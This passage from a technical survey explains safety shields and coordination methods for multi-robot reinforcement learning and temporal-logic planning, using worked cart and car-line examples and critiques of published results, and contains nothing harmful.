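The shield checks only the state that the robot is about to enter. Earlier methods verified every state in advance, which can take exponentially more computation as the number of state variables grows. If a simulation runs out of time, the shield can safely treat the state as unrecoverable.

Suppose cart A is driving towards cart B, which has broken down, and A must stay at least 1 metre from B. At the start of each one-second step, A can change its speed by at most 1 m/s, up to a maximum of 4 m/s, and it then moves at the new speed for the whole step. If A has just moved at 4 m/s, it needs another 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 metres to stop. From 3 m/s it needs 3 metres, from 2 m/s it needs 1 metre, and from 1 m/s it needs none. The learned controller always proposes to go as fast as possible, and the backup policy brakes.

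| Step | Speed and gap before | Proposed speed | Gap if cart A then brakes to rest | Action | Speed and gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 m/s, 16 m | 4 m/s | 16 − 4 − 6 = 6 m | accept | 4 m/s, 12 m |
| 2 | 4 m/s, 12 m | 4 m/s | 12 − 4 − 6 = 2 m | accept | 4 m/s, 8 m |
| 3 | 4 m/s, 8 m | 4 m/s | 8 − 4 − 6 = −2 m | brake | 3 m/s, 5 m |
| 4 | 3 m/s, 5 m | 4 m/s | 5 − 4 − 6 = −5 m | brake | 2 m/s, 3 m |
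| 5 | 2 m/s, 3 m | 3 m/s | 3 − 3 − 3 = −3 m | brake | 1 m/s, 2 m |
| 6 | 1 m/s, 2 m | 2 m/s | 2 − 2 − 1 = −1 m | brake | 0 m/s, 2 m |
| 7 | 0 m/s, 2 m | 1 m/s | 2 − 1 − 0 = 1 m | accept | 1 m/s, 1 m |
| 8 | 1 m/s, 1 m | 2 m/s | 1 − 2 − 1 = −2 m | brake | 0 m/s, 1 m |

The proposal at step 3 would have passed a check of the next position alone, because it leaves a 4-metre gap. Cart A would then have crashed two steps later, even under full braking.

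The safety proof is by induction. The robot starts in the chosen set, so the first state is recoverable. Now suppose the current state is recoverable. If the robot carries out the proposed action, the next state is recoverable because the shield has just checked it. If the robot follows the backup policy instead, it moves one step along a run that stays safe and ends in the chosen set, so the next state is also recoverable. The robot therefore never leaves the recoverable states.

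Bastani's proof assumes known, deterministic motion and accurate perception. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) applies the idea to motion models learned from data, so its safety argument also needs an analysis of the model's uncertainty. It assumes the designer already has a linear backup controller and a set of states that this controller keeps the system within.

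Bastani tested the shield on a simulated cart that balances a pole while moving to the right. The pole would fall if the cart stood still, so the backup policy must actively balance it. The method for verifying the balancing controller requires polynomial equations of motion, so Bastani approximated the cart's equations with polynomials. The proof therefore does not strictly cover this experiment, and the experiment's safety figures are measurements.

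The learned controller was trained on runs of 200 steps. On runs of that length, it was safe even without a shield and travelled further than the shielded version. On runs of 1,000 steps, almost none of the states it visited without the shield were safe, while the shielded version remained safe throughout. A shielded version whose backup policy could balance the pole but not recover from a faster motion was equally safe but hardly moved.

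### Braking only the agents that need it

A team can use the same shield by treating all its robots as one large robot, but then every robot brakes when any one is in danger. *MAMPS* (Zhang, Bastani and Kumar, 2019) instead switches robots to the backup policy one group at a time. Trying every combination would take up to 2ⁿ checks for n robots, so the algorithm starts with all robots on their learned controllers, switches those that would not be recoverable, and checks again.

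The algorithm repeats the check because one robot's braking can endanger another. Suppose that at step 3 in the table, cart C is following 4 metres behind cart A at 4 m/s, while cart D is in another aisle. The algorithm first switches cart A to braking. Cart A will now move 3 metres and cart C 4 metres, which leaves 3 metres between them. If both then brake to a stop, cart A moves another 3 metres and cart C another 6, and they touch. The algorithm therefore switches cart C to braking as well, which keeps the gap at 4 metres, and lets cart D continue.

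If the search stalls, all robots switch to the backup policy. This is safe whenever the current state is recoverable, so the induction works as before. Zhang and colleagues prove safety for any learned controllers, but their shield needs the full joint state and a correct model of every robot. They leave partial observation to future work.

The MAMPS experiments measured performance over 500 episodes with three or four robots and three or four obstacles. With four of each and no shield, robots stayed safe for a whole episode less than half the time. Both the simple shield and MAMPS kept every robot safe in every episode. Robots reached their goals far more often under MAMPS than under the simple shield, often by a factor of about ten. With three robots, MAMPS did almost as well on this measure as using no shield, but with four it did substantially worse, probably because more encounters between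 robots caused more braking.

### Safe and stuck

In the braking example, cart A stops 1 metre from cart B. The learned controller outputs a speed of 1 m/s, the shield blocks it, and this repeats forever. The induction allows this because it doesn't require robots to make progress.

The shield also allows the two carts to brake to a stop face to face in the one-lane passage, where they deadlock. Every state leading to the stop is recoverable, and the final state belongs to the chosen set because both carts are safely at rest. Excluding such rest states from the chosen set prevents the deadlock, but guaranteeing crossings still requires a progress measure or a deadline.

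*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) reports this kind of obstruction in simulations where an agent had to pass through rotating gates. In the hardest version, the ordinary backup policy kept pushing the agent back from the first gate, and by the end of training most runs could not get past it. Banerjee and colleagues replace the single backup action with a search over the next few steps for the sequence of recoverable states with the highest total reward, including the learned controller's estimate of later rewards. If the search fails, the agent uses the ordinary backup policy.

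Safety follows from the same induction. Banerjee and colleagues also bound the average reward that these interventions lose compared with the best possible action. In the limit of infinitely many search samples, the bound shrinks in proportion to γⁿ, where γ is the discount factor and n is the number of search steps. The bound does not guarantee liveness, because it covers only discounted reward in states where the shield intervenes, and a learned controller that stands still may never trigger the shield.

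On eight tasks with moving obstacles, the paper's results average about 21 interventions per episode with the search and 90 without it. This matches the claimed 76 per cent reduction, although the paper's text gives the averages as 24.7 and 124.1. Each search took about 0.4 seconds, and the method needs a perfect deterministic model.

Abrupt braking can also be a problem in itself. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) points out that model predictive shielding can jump from the proposed action straight to full braking. The paper's decentralised filter instead uses a control barrier function, which measures the safety margin remaining under a backup policy that brakes every vehicle to a standstill. The filter limits how fast this margin can fall, which can make interventions gentler, but a standstill still satisfies the safety condition.

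### Shorter horizons for timed tasks

Some recent planners include deadlines in the task but do not prove that a plan will always exist. *Robustness-Based Synthesis for Time Window Temporal Logic Specifications via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (Smith, Ahmad and Leahy, 2026) considers a single robot with a sequence of timed tasks. In its example, the robot must stay in regions A, B and C in turn, each within its own time window, while avoiding an obstacle for 50 steps.

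An automaton keeps track of which task is current, and the planner looks ahead only to the end of that task's window. This shortens the horizon from 50 steps to at most 11 and reduces the number of binary variables in the optimisation problem from 150 to about 30. In tests, this reduced solving time, and the saving grew with the number of tasks. The robot also recovered from a push that made a fixed plan fail.

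Their theorem guarantees that the robot completes the sequence *if* the planner finds a solution with positive robustness at every step. Otherwise, the algorithm reports infeasibility and stops. Suppose the robot finishes its task in region A at a point eleven steps from region B, whose window lasts only ten steps. The planner can allow this because it plans only as far as region A. A terminal condition that kept region B within reach would prevent it, but the method has none. The theorem also requires each plan to satisfy the whole remaining sequence, but each plan ends with the current task's window, so it is hard to see how any plan before the last task could do so.

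When no plan can meet a requirement, a controller can relax it. According to *Scenario MPC with STL Specifications and Pareto-Based Feasibility Repair* (2026), existing methods loosen the spatial or time limits, or satisfy only part of the specification. The paper's own method calculates the trade-offs between agents' objectives. Such repairs let the robots keep moving, but any guarantee then applies to the relaxed requirement.

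### Learned planners for large teams

In *Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion*, Eappen, Xiong and colleagues (2026) generate plans for much larger teams with a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into a trajectory by removing the noise in small steps. They trained it on 10,000 single-agent trajectories. During planning, they repeatedly adjust all the agents' trajectories to increase robustness. In the final part of planning, they also simulate the agents' controllers and penalise plans that the agents would have trouble following.

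The planner then calculates each plan's exact robustness and draws new plans, up to 40 times, for any agent whose plan has too low a robustness. A plan that passes this check satisfies its STL formula. If no plan passes, the planner returns the best one it has found. In either case, the agents may fail to follow the plan, because Eappen and colleagues use the penalty to encourage them to follow it but do not prove that they will.

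During the run, a learned controller steers each agent using the positions of others within its sensing radius. If its control barrier function met the required condition in every state, agents that started safely would never collide. Agents did collide in the experiments, so the controller did not achieve that guarantee. The time bounds apply only to the order of points in the plan, so an agent that slows down to avoid others can reach those points late and still count as successful.

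Eappen and colleagues measured success as completing the task without a collision. With 32 agents, their method succeeded at least 84 per cent of the time, while a conventional method that planned for each agent separately averaged 64 per cent. On a larger map, the safety rate fell from 95 per cent with 32 agents to 42 per cent with 128. On maps with obstacles, the local controllers could deadlock because they prioritised immediate safety over completing the trajectory.

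## Dividing a team requirement among its agents

One controller can command two carts, but planning for all the carts at once becomes impractical as the team grows. Each cart either waits at its end or is in one of the four cells, so it has five possible positions. Two carts have 5² = 25 joint positions, and ten carts have 5¹⁰, almost 10 million. If each cart also has a task with three stages, ten carts have 15¹⁰ combinations, or about 577 billion. Planning for each cart separately would involve ten problems with only 15 states each. But the carts get in each other's way and may need each other's help, so separate plans guarantee nothing about the team unless they are coordinated. Vlahakis and colleagues coordinated them by having agents take turns replanning around the motion that the others had announced.

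### Tasks that request help

*Multi-Agent Planning under Local LTL Specifications and Event-Based Synchronization* (Tumova and Dimarogonas, 2016) starts from a separate LTL task for each agent, which may include requests to other agents. In its example, three robots work in a building with five rooms. Robot 1 must load a heavy object with robot 2's help and unload it, then keep loading and unloading two light objects forever. Robot 2 must repeat five jobs in order, and robot 3 must photograph the room at the moment robot 2 does the fifth job. Robot 3 must also patrol three rooms.

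The formulas refer to *services*, which are the events that matter to some task, such as loading an object or taking a photograph. Driving from room to room is a silent action. Whether robot 1 has done its task depends only on the moments when robot 1 itself provides a service, and on what the others are providing at those same moments. The first part of its task is

F(*load* ∧ *help* ∧ X *unload*).

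Here, X means "at robot 1's next service", so the robot may drive for any length of time between loading and unloading. This matters because nobody knows how long each movement will take.

A central planner would have to combine the movements of all three robots. Each robot has 144 states, so together they have 144³, about 3 million, before the planner adds the automata that track their tasks. Tumova and Dimarogonas replace this with a series of short problems:

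1. **Group the agents.** Look h steps ahead in each agent's Büchi automaton. Agents whose tasks may involve each other's services within those steps form a group, and any other agent plans alone.
2. **Rank what counts as progress.** For each group, combine the automata up to h steps ahead and measure how close each combination is to an accepting state, starting with the agent that has the highest priority.
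3. **Find a route.** Add the agents' possible movements over the next H steps, and choose the shortest path to the state with the most progress. Keep the previous plan unless the new one achieves more.
4. **Act, then repeat.** Carry out the first step. If an agent's automaton has reached an accepting state, move that agent to the end of the priority order.

Keeping the old plan unless a new one is better prevents the endless postponement that replanning can cause. The changing priorities prevent starvation because each agent eventually comes first.

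The groups are often small because they change during the run. Robots 1 and 2 need to plan together while the heavy object is waiting, but not afterwards. In the simulation, no group had more than two robots. The combined system for a pair had thousands of states, while the system for a single robot had tens to hundreds.

### Synchronising only when it matters

If every robot has to finish its current step before any of them starts the next, the slowest robot sets the pace. Tumova and Dimarogonas therefore let a robot continue through its silent actions without waiting. It stops to synchronise only in these cases:

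- its next action provides a service;
- its automaton has reached an accepting state;
- it has come to the end of its plan;
- another robot has asked to synchronise.

A single request makes every robot finish its current step and wait for the others, and then they all replan.

Event-based synchronisation reduced the number of planning rounds but did not always save time. When each step took a random 5 to 10 time units, robot 2 needed 54 rounds and about 477 time units to provide its first seven services with full synchronisation. With event-based synchronisation, it needed about 30 rounds but 494 time units. Event-based synchronisation did save time when robot 2 was faster than the others, taking 1 to 5 time units per step. Robot 2 then finished in about 356 time units, compared with 458 under full synchronisation.

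Tumova and Dimarogonas prove that every agent eventually satisfies its task if two assumptions hold whenever the agents replan. First, an accepting state must lie within the h steps that the planner examines in the automata. Second, the group must be able to make progress within H steps of movement, with the highest-priority agent providing at least one service on the way. The proof also assumes that each agent can reach any of its states from any other. Extra formulas or lower-level controllers must handle collisions.

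If an assumption fails because the horizon H is too short, the planner extends it. In the simulation, H was normally 5 but sometimes had to rise to 9. If no extension helps, an earlier service has made some task impossible. The algorithm then goes back to a point where the agents could have provided a different service, and forbids the choice they made. However, the agents have already acted, and going back cannot always undo what they did. For example, a robot that took a photograph its formula forbade can return to an earlier room, but it will still have violated the formula.

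Very long horizons avoid this problem. It is enough for h to match the number of states in the largest automaton and for H to match the number of states in the largest model of an agent's movements, but the planning problem can then become as large as the central one. Tumova and Dimarogonas suggest choosing horizons based on the typical distance between services.

### Deadlines that can slip

When tasks have deadlines, one agent may have to wait for another and finish late. *Time window temporal logic* can express tasks such as "stay at B for two steps within the first six, then at A for one step within the next five". A *temporal relaxation* adds a number of steps to each deadline. *Time Window Temporal Logic* (2016) explains that a negative number means the agent finishes early, while a positive number lets it finish late, which would violate the original formula.

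*Decentralized Safe Reactive Planning under TWTL Specifications* (Peterson, Buyukkocak and colleagues, 2020) uses such relaxations to keep a team moving. Each agent has its own task and doesn't know the others' tasks. Before the run, it computes an *energy* for every state. Like Ding and colleagues' V, this is the length of the shortest path from that state to the goal, which here is the end of the agent's task.

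During the run, each agent plans H moves ahead and exchanges plans with any agent within 2H moves, since agents further apart cannot collide in H moves. The agent with the lowest energy has priority and must make a move that lowers its energy further. The others plan around it in order of priority, and agents that have finished their tasks come last.

To guarantee that n agents never collide, Peterson and colleagues require the map to be *n-connected*, meaning it stays in one piece when any n − 1 places are removed. Every place then has at least n neighbours. Each of the other n − 1 agents can block at most one neighbour, so an agent always has somewhere to go. The two carts do not meet this condition, because a cart that cannot reverse has only one cell to move into.

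The condition also becomes harder to meet as the team grows, even if the agents rarely come near each other. Peterson and colleagues tested five agents on a grid of 6 × 6 × 3 cells. A corner cell in that grid has at most seven neighbours, so their theorem could not cover eight agents.

On a map that meets the condition, the team cannot deadlock. The lowest energy among the unfinished agents falls at every step, so the agents all finish, one after another. The theorem guarantees that each delay is finite but gives no bound on it in advance. A deadline is a safety property, so the relaxation in effect replaces it with a liveness property, "the agent eventually completes its task".

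The argument also relies on each task ending. If agents kept receiving new tasks, an agent with a long journey could keep giving way to neighbours with short ones. Tumova and Dimarogonas avoid this by moving an agent to the back of the order after each success.

In the five-agent simulation, only agent 1 missed a deadline, by one step, because it had to wait for agent 2 to leave region B. Planning three moves ahead took about 0.03 seconds per update, while planning four took 1.6 seconds and produced the same paths. Peterson and colleagues also flew five small quadrotors, which had to avoid flying directly below one another, a restriction the theorem doesn't cover.

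A designer can relax other parts of a task besides its deadlines. *Optimal Control Synthesis with Relaxed Global Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024) revises the sequence of events required by a single task for a whole team.

### Promises between agents

Agents can also coordinate before the run and then act without communicating. An *assume-guarantee contract* states what an agent may assume about the others and what it must guarantee in return. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) uses such contracts to replace one large shield for the team with a small shield for each agent.

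Write ⟨A⟩ C ⟨G⟩ for "if A holds, component C guarantees G". The designer numbers the agents and chooses a promise φᵢ for each, so that all the promises together imply the team's safety requirement. The proof rule is then:

- ⟨true⟩ agent 1 ⟨φ₁⟩
- ⟨φ₁⟩ agent 2 ⟨φ₂⟩
- ⟨φ₁ ∧ φ₂⟩ agent 3 ⟨φ₃⟩, and so on up to agent n
- therefore ⟨true⟩ all agents together ⟨φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φₙ⟩

To build agent i's shield, the designer first removes from the model all behaviour that the earlier promises exclude. The designer then reduces the model to the variables agent i observes and computes a shield for φᵢ in the reduced model. An observation counts as safe only if every state that could produce it is safe.

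The order of the agents prevents circular reasoning. Suppose we assumed that the carts never crash when proving cart A safe, and again when proving cart B safe. Both proofs would succeed even if the carts drove straight at each other, because we would have assumed the conclusion. Under the rule, agent 1 must satisfy φ₁ without relying on any other agent. Agent 2 can then rely on φ₁ because the team already satisfies it, agent 3 can rely on φ₁ and φ₂, and so on.

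The eight-step timetable provides suitable promises for the two carts. Cart A promises to be in the passage only during steps 1 to 4 of each round, and cart B only during steps 5 to 8. Each cart can keep its promise on its own if it can read a clock, and together the promises rule out a crash. They also let both carts cross, unlike the cautious filter, which forbade both from entering.

If the wheels may slip, however, cart A can never be sure of leaving the passage in time. It can then keep its promise only if its shield never lets it enter. The rule covers only safety, so it allows this shield even though cart A never crosses.

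### A line of cars

Brorholt and colleagues' main example is a line of n cars, numbered from back to front. The environment drives the front car, n, and an agent drives each of the others. The agent driving car i observes its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap dᵢ between them. Every second it chooses an acceleration of −2, 0 or 2 m/s². Speeds range from 20 m/s forwards to 10 m/s in reverse. If two cars touch, they are damaged and stop, and neither can be controlled any longer. The team must keep every gap above 0 and below 200 metres.

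The obvious approach is to give each car a shield that maintains the gap ahead of it. This works for car 1, which is at the back. Suppose cars 1 and 2 are both travelling at 10 m/s when car 2 starts to brake as hard as it can and then reverses. If car 1 holds its speed for one second before it also brakes, the gap shrinks by 20 metres in total. The shield must therefore stop car 1 from holding its speed when the gap is 20 metres or less.

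No such shield exists for car 2, because car 1 might run into it from behind. Car 2 would then be unable to move, and car 3 could reverse into it or drive more than 200 metres away. Seeing car 1 would not help, because car 2 cannot control what car 1 does. Every controlled car except car 1 has this problem.

The promises solve it, starting from the back:

1. Car 1 promises to keep 0 < d₁ < 200. It needs no help, because there is no car behind it.
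2. Car 2 may now assume that car 1 never hits it. The collision that ruled out a shield can no longer happen, so car 2 can promise to keep 0 < d₂ < 200.
3. Car 3 relies on car 2 in the same way, and so on up to car n − 1.

Human drivers reason in much the same way when they watch the car in front and trust the driver behind.

Because the cars are alike, the designer can compute one shield and reuse it for all of them. Brorholt and colleagues compared this with computing a single shield for the whole team:

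| Problem | One shield for the team | Separate shields |
|---|---|---|
| 3 cars, gaps up to 200 m | less than 3 per cent done after 12 hours | 6.5 seconds |
| 3 cars, gaps up to 50 m | 78 minutes | 3 seconds |
| 10 cars, gaps up to 200 m | out of reach | the same 6.5-second shield |
| Chemical plant with 10 units | infeasible | less than 1 second |

The shields also made learning easier. Brorholt and colleagues trained the agents in a ten-car line one at a time, which they call cascading learning. Each agent's penalty was the sum of the gaps it left over 100 seconds, so driving closer lowered the penalty. Random driving gave a total penalty of 71,871. Cascading learning reduced it to 26,435, while a single shielded policy that controlled all the cars barely improved on random driving.

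Without a shield, MAPPO, a standard learning algorithm for teams, achieved a lower cost of 16,854 in its best run. But its cars followed each other so closely that they risked crashing, and many of its other policies were much worse. In the chemical plant, cascading learning had the lowest cost, at 172, compared with 291 for the best MAPPO policy and 292 for the single shielded policy.

The designer still has to choose the promises by hand, which Brorholt and colleagues describe as "an art". Their method also requires a finite-state model, so the designer has to divide speeds and distances into discrete values.

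### When one promise fails

An agent may break its promise because of a fault, because the model was wrong, or deliberately. The proof rule shows which other guarantees are then no longer proven. Suppose car 3 in a line of ten hits car 4. The team requirement has already failed, because it included the gap between them. Car 4 can no longer guarantee to stay clear of car 5, which had relied on it to do so. If car 4 does hit car 5, car 5 can then hit car 6, and so on towards the front. The cars ahead may still avoid a crash, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

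Cars 1 and 2 do not rely on any guarantee from car 3, so the proof still covers them. Whether they are safe in practice depends on how well the model represents a collision. If the crash stops car 3 faster than its brakes could, car 2 may need a larger gap than its shield requires.

Some agents must guarantee more than the team requirement includes. In the chemical plant, ten units pass material along to two consumers. No unit may overflow, and units 9 and 10, which supply the consumers, must never run empty. Unit 9 cannot guarantee this alone, because its outside supplier can't always meet the demand. Brorholt and colleagues therefore have every unit guarantee that it will never run empty. If unit 4 ran empty, the team requirement would still hold at that moment, but units further along could then run out, possibly including unit 9 or 10.

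### Working from an outdated plan

Agents that are out of contact may also follow different versions of the plan. In *Iterative Motion Planning in Multi-agent Systems with Opportunistic Communication under Disturbance*, Thelasingha, Julius and colleagues (2025) study a team of drones and ground vehicles that must visit a set of sites. A central planner can revise the plan at every step, but a drone receives the new version only when it meets a ground vehicle or reaches a base.

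The planner therefore leaves a drone's instructions unchanged until the next meeting and revises only what comes afterwards. Suppose a drone has been told to visit a site at step 6 and meet its ground vehicle at step 10. If the planner finds a better plan at step 3, that plan must still include the visit and the meeting, because the drone will be following its old instructions. The planner can redirect the ground vehicle immediately, as long as the vehicle still reaches the meeting point on time, since the drone depends on it being there.

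If nothing disturbs the agents and the list of sites stays the same, the team visits every site. The drone's version always matches the planner's up to their next meeting, where the drone receives the rest.

A gust of wind can push a drone off its path. Thelasingha and colleagues call a disturbance *n-step recoverable* if, n steps later, the agent can be where its original plan puts it at that time. The agent therefore has to make up lost time as well as return to its route. If the gust comes at step 4, a drone that catches up by step 6 reaches both the site and the meeting on time. One that catches up at step 8 misses the site but makes the meeting, where the planner can give it new instructions.

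For the team to finish despite disturbances, the theorem looks at each agent's last planned site visit before its next meeting and picks the agent whose visit is latest. It requires that:

- nobody adds new sites, although the planner may remove some;
- this agent recovers from every disturbance in time for its next meeting;
- it also recovers in time for that last site visit.

The agents then complete at least one site in each round of synchronisation, so N sites take at most N rounds. The progress measure is the number of sites left. However, the proof also concludes that all the agents meet as planned, which seems to require every agent, not just this one, to recover in time for its own meeting.

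Thelasingha and colleagues tested the method with four drones and two ground vehicles that had to monitor a road. A drone's battery held little more than 1 per cent as much energy as a ground vehicle's, so the drones had to keep returning to recharge, and they received new plans each time. The team completed the task when the theorem's conditions held, though delays were longer when disturbances were more severe. In some runs, the disturbances made the task infeasible and the team abandoned it.

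## Acting safely when one observer sees only part of the state

Each shield in the line of cars determines which actions are safe from the latest reading alone. A controller that also uses its earlier readings and actions can rule out more states and therefore permit more actions.

### Tracking every possible state

The *belief support* is the set of all states consistent with what an observer has seen and done so far. The observer maintains it as follows:

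1. Start with all possible initial states and discard those that contradict the first observation.
2. After each action, replace every state in the set with all the states that the action can lead to.
3. Discard those that contradict the new observation.
4. Permit the next action only if it is safe from every state that is left.

If K is the current belief support, a the action and z the new observation, the next belief support is

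K′ = { s′ : P(s′ | s, a) > 0 for some s in K, and O(z | s′) > 0 }.

Here P gives the probability of each transition, and O gives the probability of each observation in a given state. The update depends only on which of these probabilities are above zero, so the observer doesn't need to know their exact values.

Suppose one controller commands both carts again, but its camera covers only cart A's end and cells 1 and 2. After a power cut, cart A is at its end and the controller has no record of where cart B is. Cart B could be at its own end, R, or in any of the four cells. The controller keeps cart A waiting and tells cart B to move. If the wheels always grip, two updates go like this:

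| | Possible positions of cart B | Camera | Positions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | R, 4, 3, 2, 1 | cells 1 and 2 empty | R, 4, 3 |
| First move | 4, 3, 2 | cells 1 and 2 empty | 4, 3 |
| Second move | 3, 2 | cells 1 and 2 empty | 3 |

The controller now knows exactly where cart B is without having seen it.

If the wheels may slip, cart B may also stay where it was. After the first move, it may be at R, 4, 3 or 2. If the picture is empty, R, 4 and 3 all remain possible, however often the controller repeats the command. Cart A must not enter, because cart B is in the passage in two of these positions. But cart B eventually appears in cell 2 with probability one. The controller can then follow it to cell 1 and out of the picture. R is now the only possible position, so cart A may enter. The camera also shows when cart A has come back to its end, so the carts can take turns forever with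 probability one, even though the controller sees only half the passage.

In step 4, an action is safe only if every belief support it can lead to has a continuation that is safe for all the states in that support. Checking each state separately is not enough. Suppose a vehicle that cannot stop is approaching a fork, and an obstacle blocks one branch, but the vehicle cannot see which. Each state has a safe way to steer, but no single choice is safe in both, so the vehicle should never have taken that road.

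### The most likely state and the number of sets

A controller could instead act on the most likely state. Suppose that when the picture is empty after a power cut, cart B is at its own end 98 per cent of the time. Cart A would then enter at once, and in one such restart in fifty it would meet cart B in the passage.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) uses a general result: whether some policy avoids the bad states with certainty depends only on the belief support, the set of states with nonzero probability, and not on how probability is spread over it. Better odds therefore don't help, because a position with a probability of one in a million counts as much as any other.

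The drawback is that a system with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 possible belief supports, one for each non-empty set of states. The two carts have 25 joint positions, which gives about 33.6 million. Often only a few of these can arise. When cart A is at its end, the camera shows cart B in cell 1, in cell 2 or not at all, so the belief support for cart B is {1}, {2} or one of the seven non-empty subsets of {R, 4, 3}. That makes nine sets, compared with 31 non-empty subsets of cart B's five positions.

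### Synthesis for tasks that end

Belief supports can also be used to build a controller from a temporal-logic formula when the controller observes only some of its inputs. Most of this work uses LTLf, which interprets the operators of LTL on finite traces. Because a finite trace has a last step, GF p requires only that p hold at that step, so LTLf suits a single crossing better than "cart A crosses infinitely often". For an endless run, each task would have to finish in a state from which the next can start.

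De Giacomo and Vardi published the basic method in 2016. It works in four steps:

1. Translate the formula into a deterministic automaton that reads all the variables and accepts exactly the finite traces that satisfy the formula.
2. Remove the hidden variables from its transitions. One visible step may now lead to several states, so collect these into a set. This is the *subset construction*, and the sets are belief supports over the automaton's states.
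3. Accept a set only if all its members accept. As Tabajara and Vardi (2020), in *LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability*, put it, the system must be sure that it is in an accepting state.
4. Treat the result as a game, and look for a strategy that reaches an accepting set whatever the visible inputs are.

*On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (Alon, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a hidden input u, a visible input i and an output o. If u is on at the last step, o must have matched i at some step. If u is off at the last step, i or o must have been on at some step. A controller that sees u can always finish in one step. A controller that cannot see u must meet both conditions and may need a second step, because when i is off, matching it means leaving o off, which fails the other condition.

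The automaton can have about 2^(2ⁿ) states for a formula with n subformulas, and naively taking subsets of those states adds another exponential. With n = 3, there are up to 256 states and about 10⁷⁷ subsets. *LTLf Synthesis Under Unreliable Input* (Hagemeier, De Giacomo and Vardi, 2024) gets the same triple-exponential bound when it uses belief supports to guarantee a backup requirement in case some inputs are wrong. But the third exponential is avoidable, because synthesis with hidden inputs is in the same worst-case complexity class as synthesis with full information.

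Alon and colleagues work with formulas instead of sets. After each step, their algorithm rewrites the formula into what remains to be satisfied for each possible value of the hidden inputs, then joins the results with "and". The joined formula serves as the belief support, and the algorithm merges formulas that are equivalent as Boolean combinations of their temporal parts. It also solves the game while building the automaton, so it can stop as soon as it finds a winning strategy.

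They compared total running times with the faster of two earlier tools, allowing 90 seconds per problem. They also ran their own tool with the game solved only after the automaton was complete:

| Problem family | Speed-up over the faster earlier tool | Speed-up from solving the game during construction |
|---|---|---|
| Coin game | 126.6 | 16.5 |
| Moving target | 27.7 | 1.2 |
| Private peek | 126.0 | 1.2 |
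| Chomp | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Single counter | 7,892.8 | 4.5 |
| Double counter | 915.8 | 5.1 |
| Nim | 32.1 | 4.6 |

Most of the gain usually comes from the new automaton construction, but in Chomp nearly all of it comes from stopping early. Only the first three families were designed with hidden inputs. In the others, Alon and colleagues hid a random half of the environment's variables.

### Shields for a learning agent

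Carr and colleagues use belief supports to shield a reinforcement-learning agent that must never enter certain bad states and must reach a target with probability one. A belief support is *winning* if some policy achieves both from it. The shield allows an action only if the next belief support is winning whichever observation arrives.

This shield keeps the target within reach, whereas one that only avoided bad states could let the agent enter a dead end. The shield cannot make the agent go to the target, so Carr and colleagues assume the agent is *fair*, meaning that in any state it visits infinitely often, it takes every allowed action infinitely often. A fair agent reaches the target with probability one, but there is no limit on how long it takes.

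The shield was tested on six grid tasks. In one, called Evade, the agent must reach an exit before a faster robot catches it. The agent sees only nearby cells, but it can scan the whole grid instead of moving. Over 5,000 episodes, agents without a shield broke the safety requirement 3,153 times on average during learning and 1,023 times afterwards, while shielded agents never broke it. Giving an agent the belief support as an extra input sped up learning but did not make it safe, because the belief support describes the past and does not show what an action could lead to.

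Some agents trained with the shield for 1,000 episodes, after which it was removed either suddenly or gradually. Sudden removal led to 1,867 violations during learning and 502 afterwards, while gradual removal led to 27 during learning and 5 afterwards. The agents had evidently learned much of what the shield enforced, but their safety was no longer guaranteed without it. The shield also gave little guidance towards distant targets. In Evade, an agent choosing actions at random reached the exit about 1 per cent of the time without a shield and 8 per cent with one.

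### Splitting the shield into parts

Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, make larger problems manageable by dividing the states into regions, such as the four quadrants of a maze, and computing a shield for each. Each region's model also includes the outside states that the agent can reach from the region in one step, and runs in the model end at those states. As the agent moves, each shield checks the part of the belief support in its own region, and the agent may take only actions that all the shields allow.

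If the regions cover every state and their models include all the initial states, the combined shield never permits a run that enters a bad state. The theorem does not guarantee that the shields always share an allowed action. When the belief support spans two regions, one shield may forbid every action the other allows.

On a 10-by-10 maze, the method cut the computing time from 598 seconds to 55, but on a 6-by-6 maze it took 2 seconds instead of 1. It also produced shields for several problems on which the single-shield method had not finished after about 28 hours.

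The paper claims safety in environments "two orders of magnitude larger" than other model-based methods can handle, but its published sizes show a smaller gain. Among the problems with a stated number of states, the largest solved with a single shield had 10,368, and the largest solved in parts had 49,235, about five times as many. The paper doesn't state the number of states for its biggest problem, Evade on a 16-by-16 grid. The smaller Evade grids have 1.6 to 3.3 states for each pair of agent and robot positions. At that rate, the 16-by-16 grid would have roughly 107,000 to 214,000 states, or ten to twenty times the single-shield maximum.

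The agents with combined shields had no violations either. The figures for unshielded agents, 3,153 and 1,023, are probably not new measurements. They are identical to the 2022 figures, which were averages over six tasks, while the new paper uses four. The designer still has to choose the regions by hand.

### Leaving room for estimation error

When positions vary continuously, an observer cannot list the possible states, but it can keep an estimate and a proven bound on the estimate's error. The controller then has to meet its requirement for every state within that bound of the estimate, since any of them could be the true state.

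*Control of Multi-agent Systems under STL Specifications based on Prescribed Performance Observers* (Zaccherini, Liu and Dimarogonas, 2026) presents a control method for agents whose tasks depend on others they cannot contact directly. Each agent runs an observer that estimates distant agents' states from what its direct neighbours pass on. The designer chooses in advance a bound δ on the estimation error, which typically shrinks over time towards a small constant. The observer continually corrects its estimate towards its neighbours' information, and the correction grows without limit as the disagreement approaches its permitted maximum, which keeps the error below δ.

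Suppose drone 1 must fly 10 metres ahead of drone 3, give or take 2 metres, and its estimate of drone 3's position is off by less than 0.5 metres. If the estimated lead is 11.7 metres, the true lead could be almost 12.2 metres, which is over the 12-metre limit. The controller must therefore keep the estimated lead between 8.5 and 11.5 metres, to leave 0.5 metres for the error.

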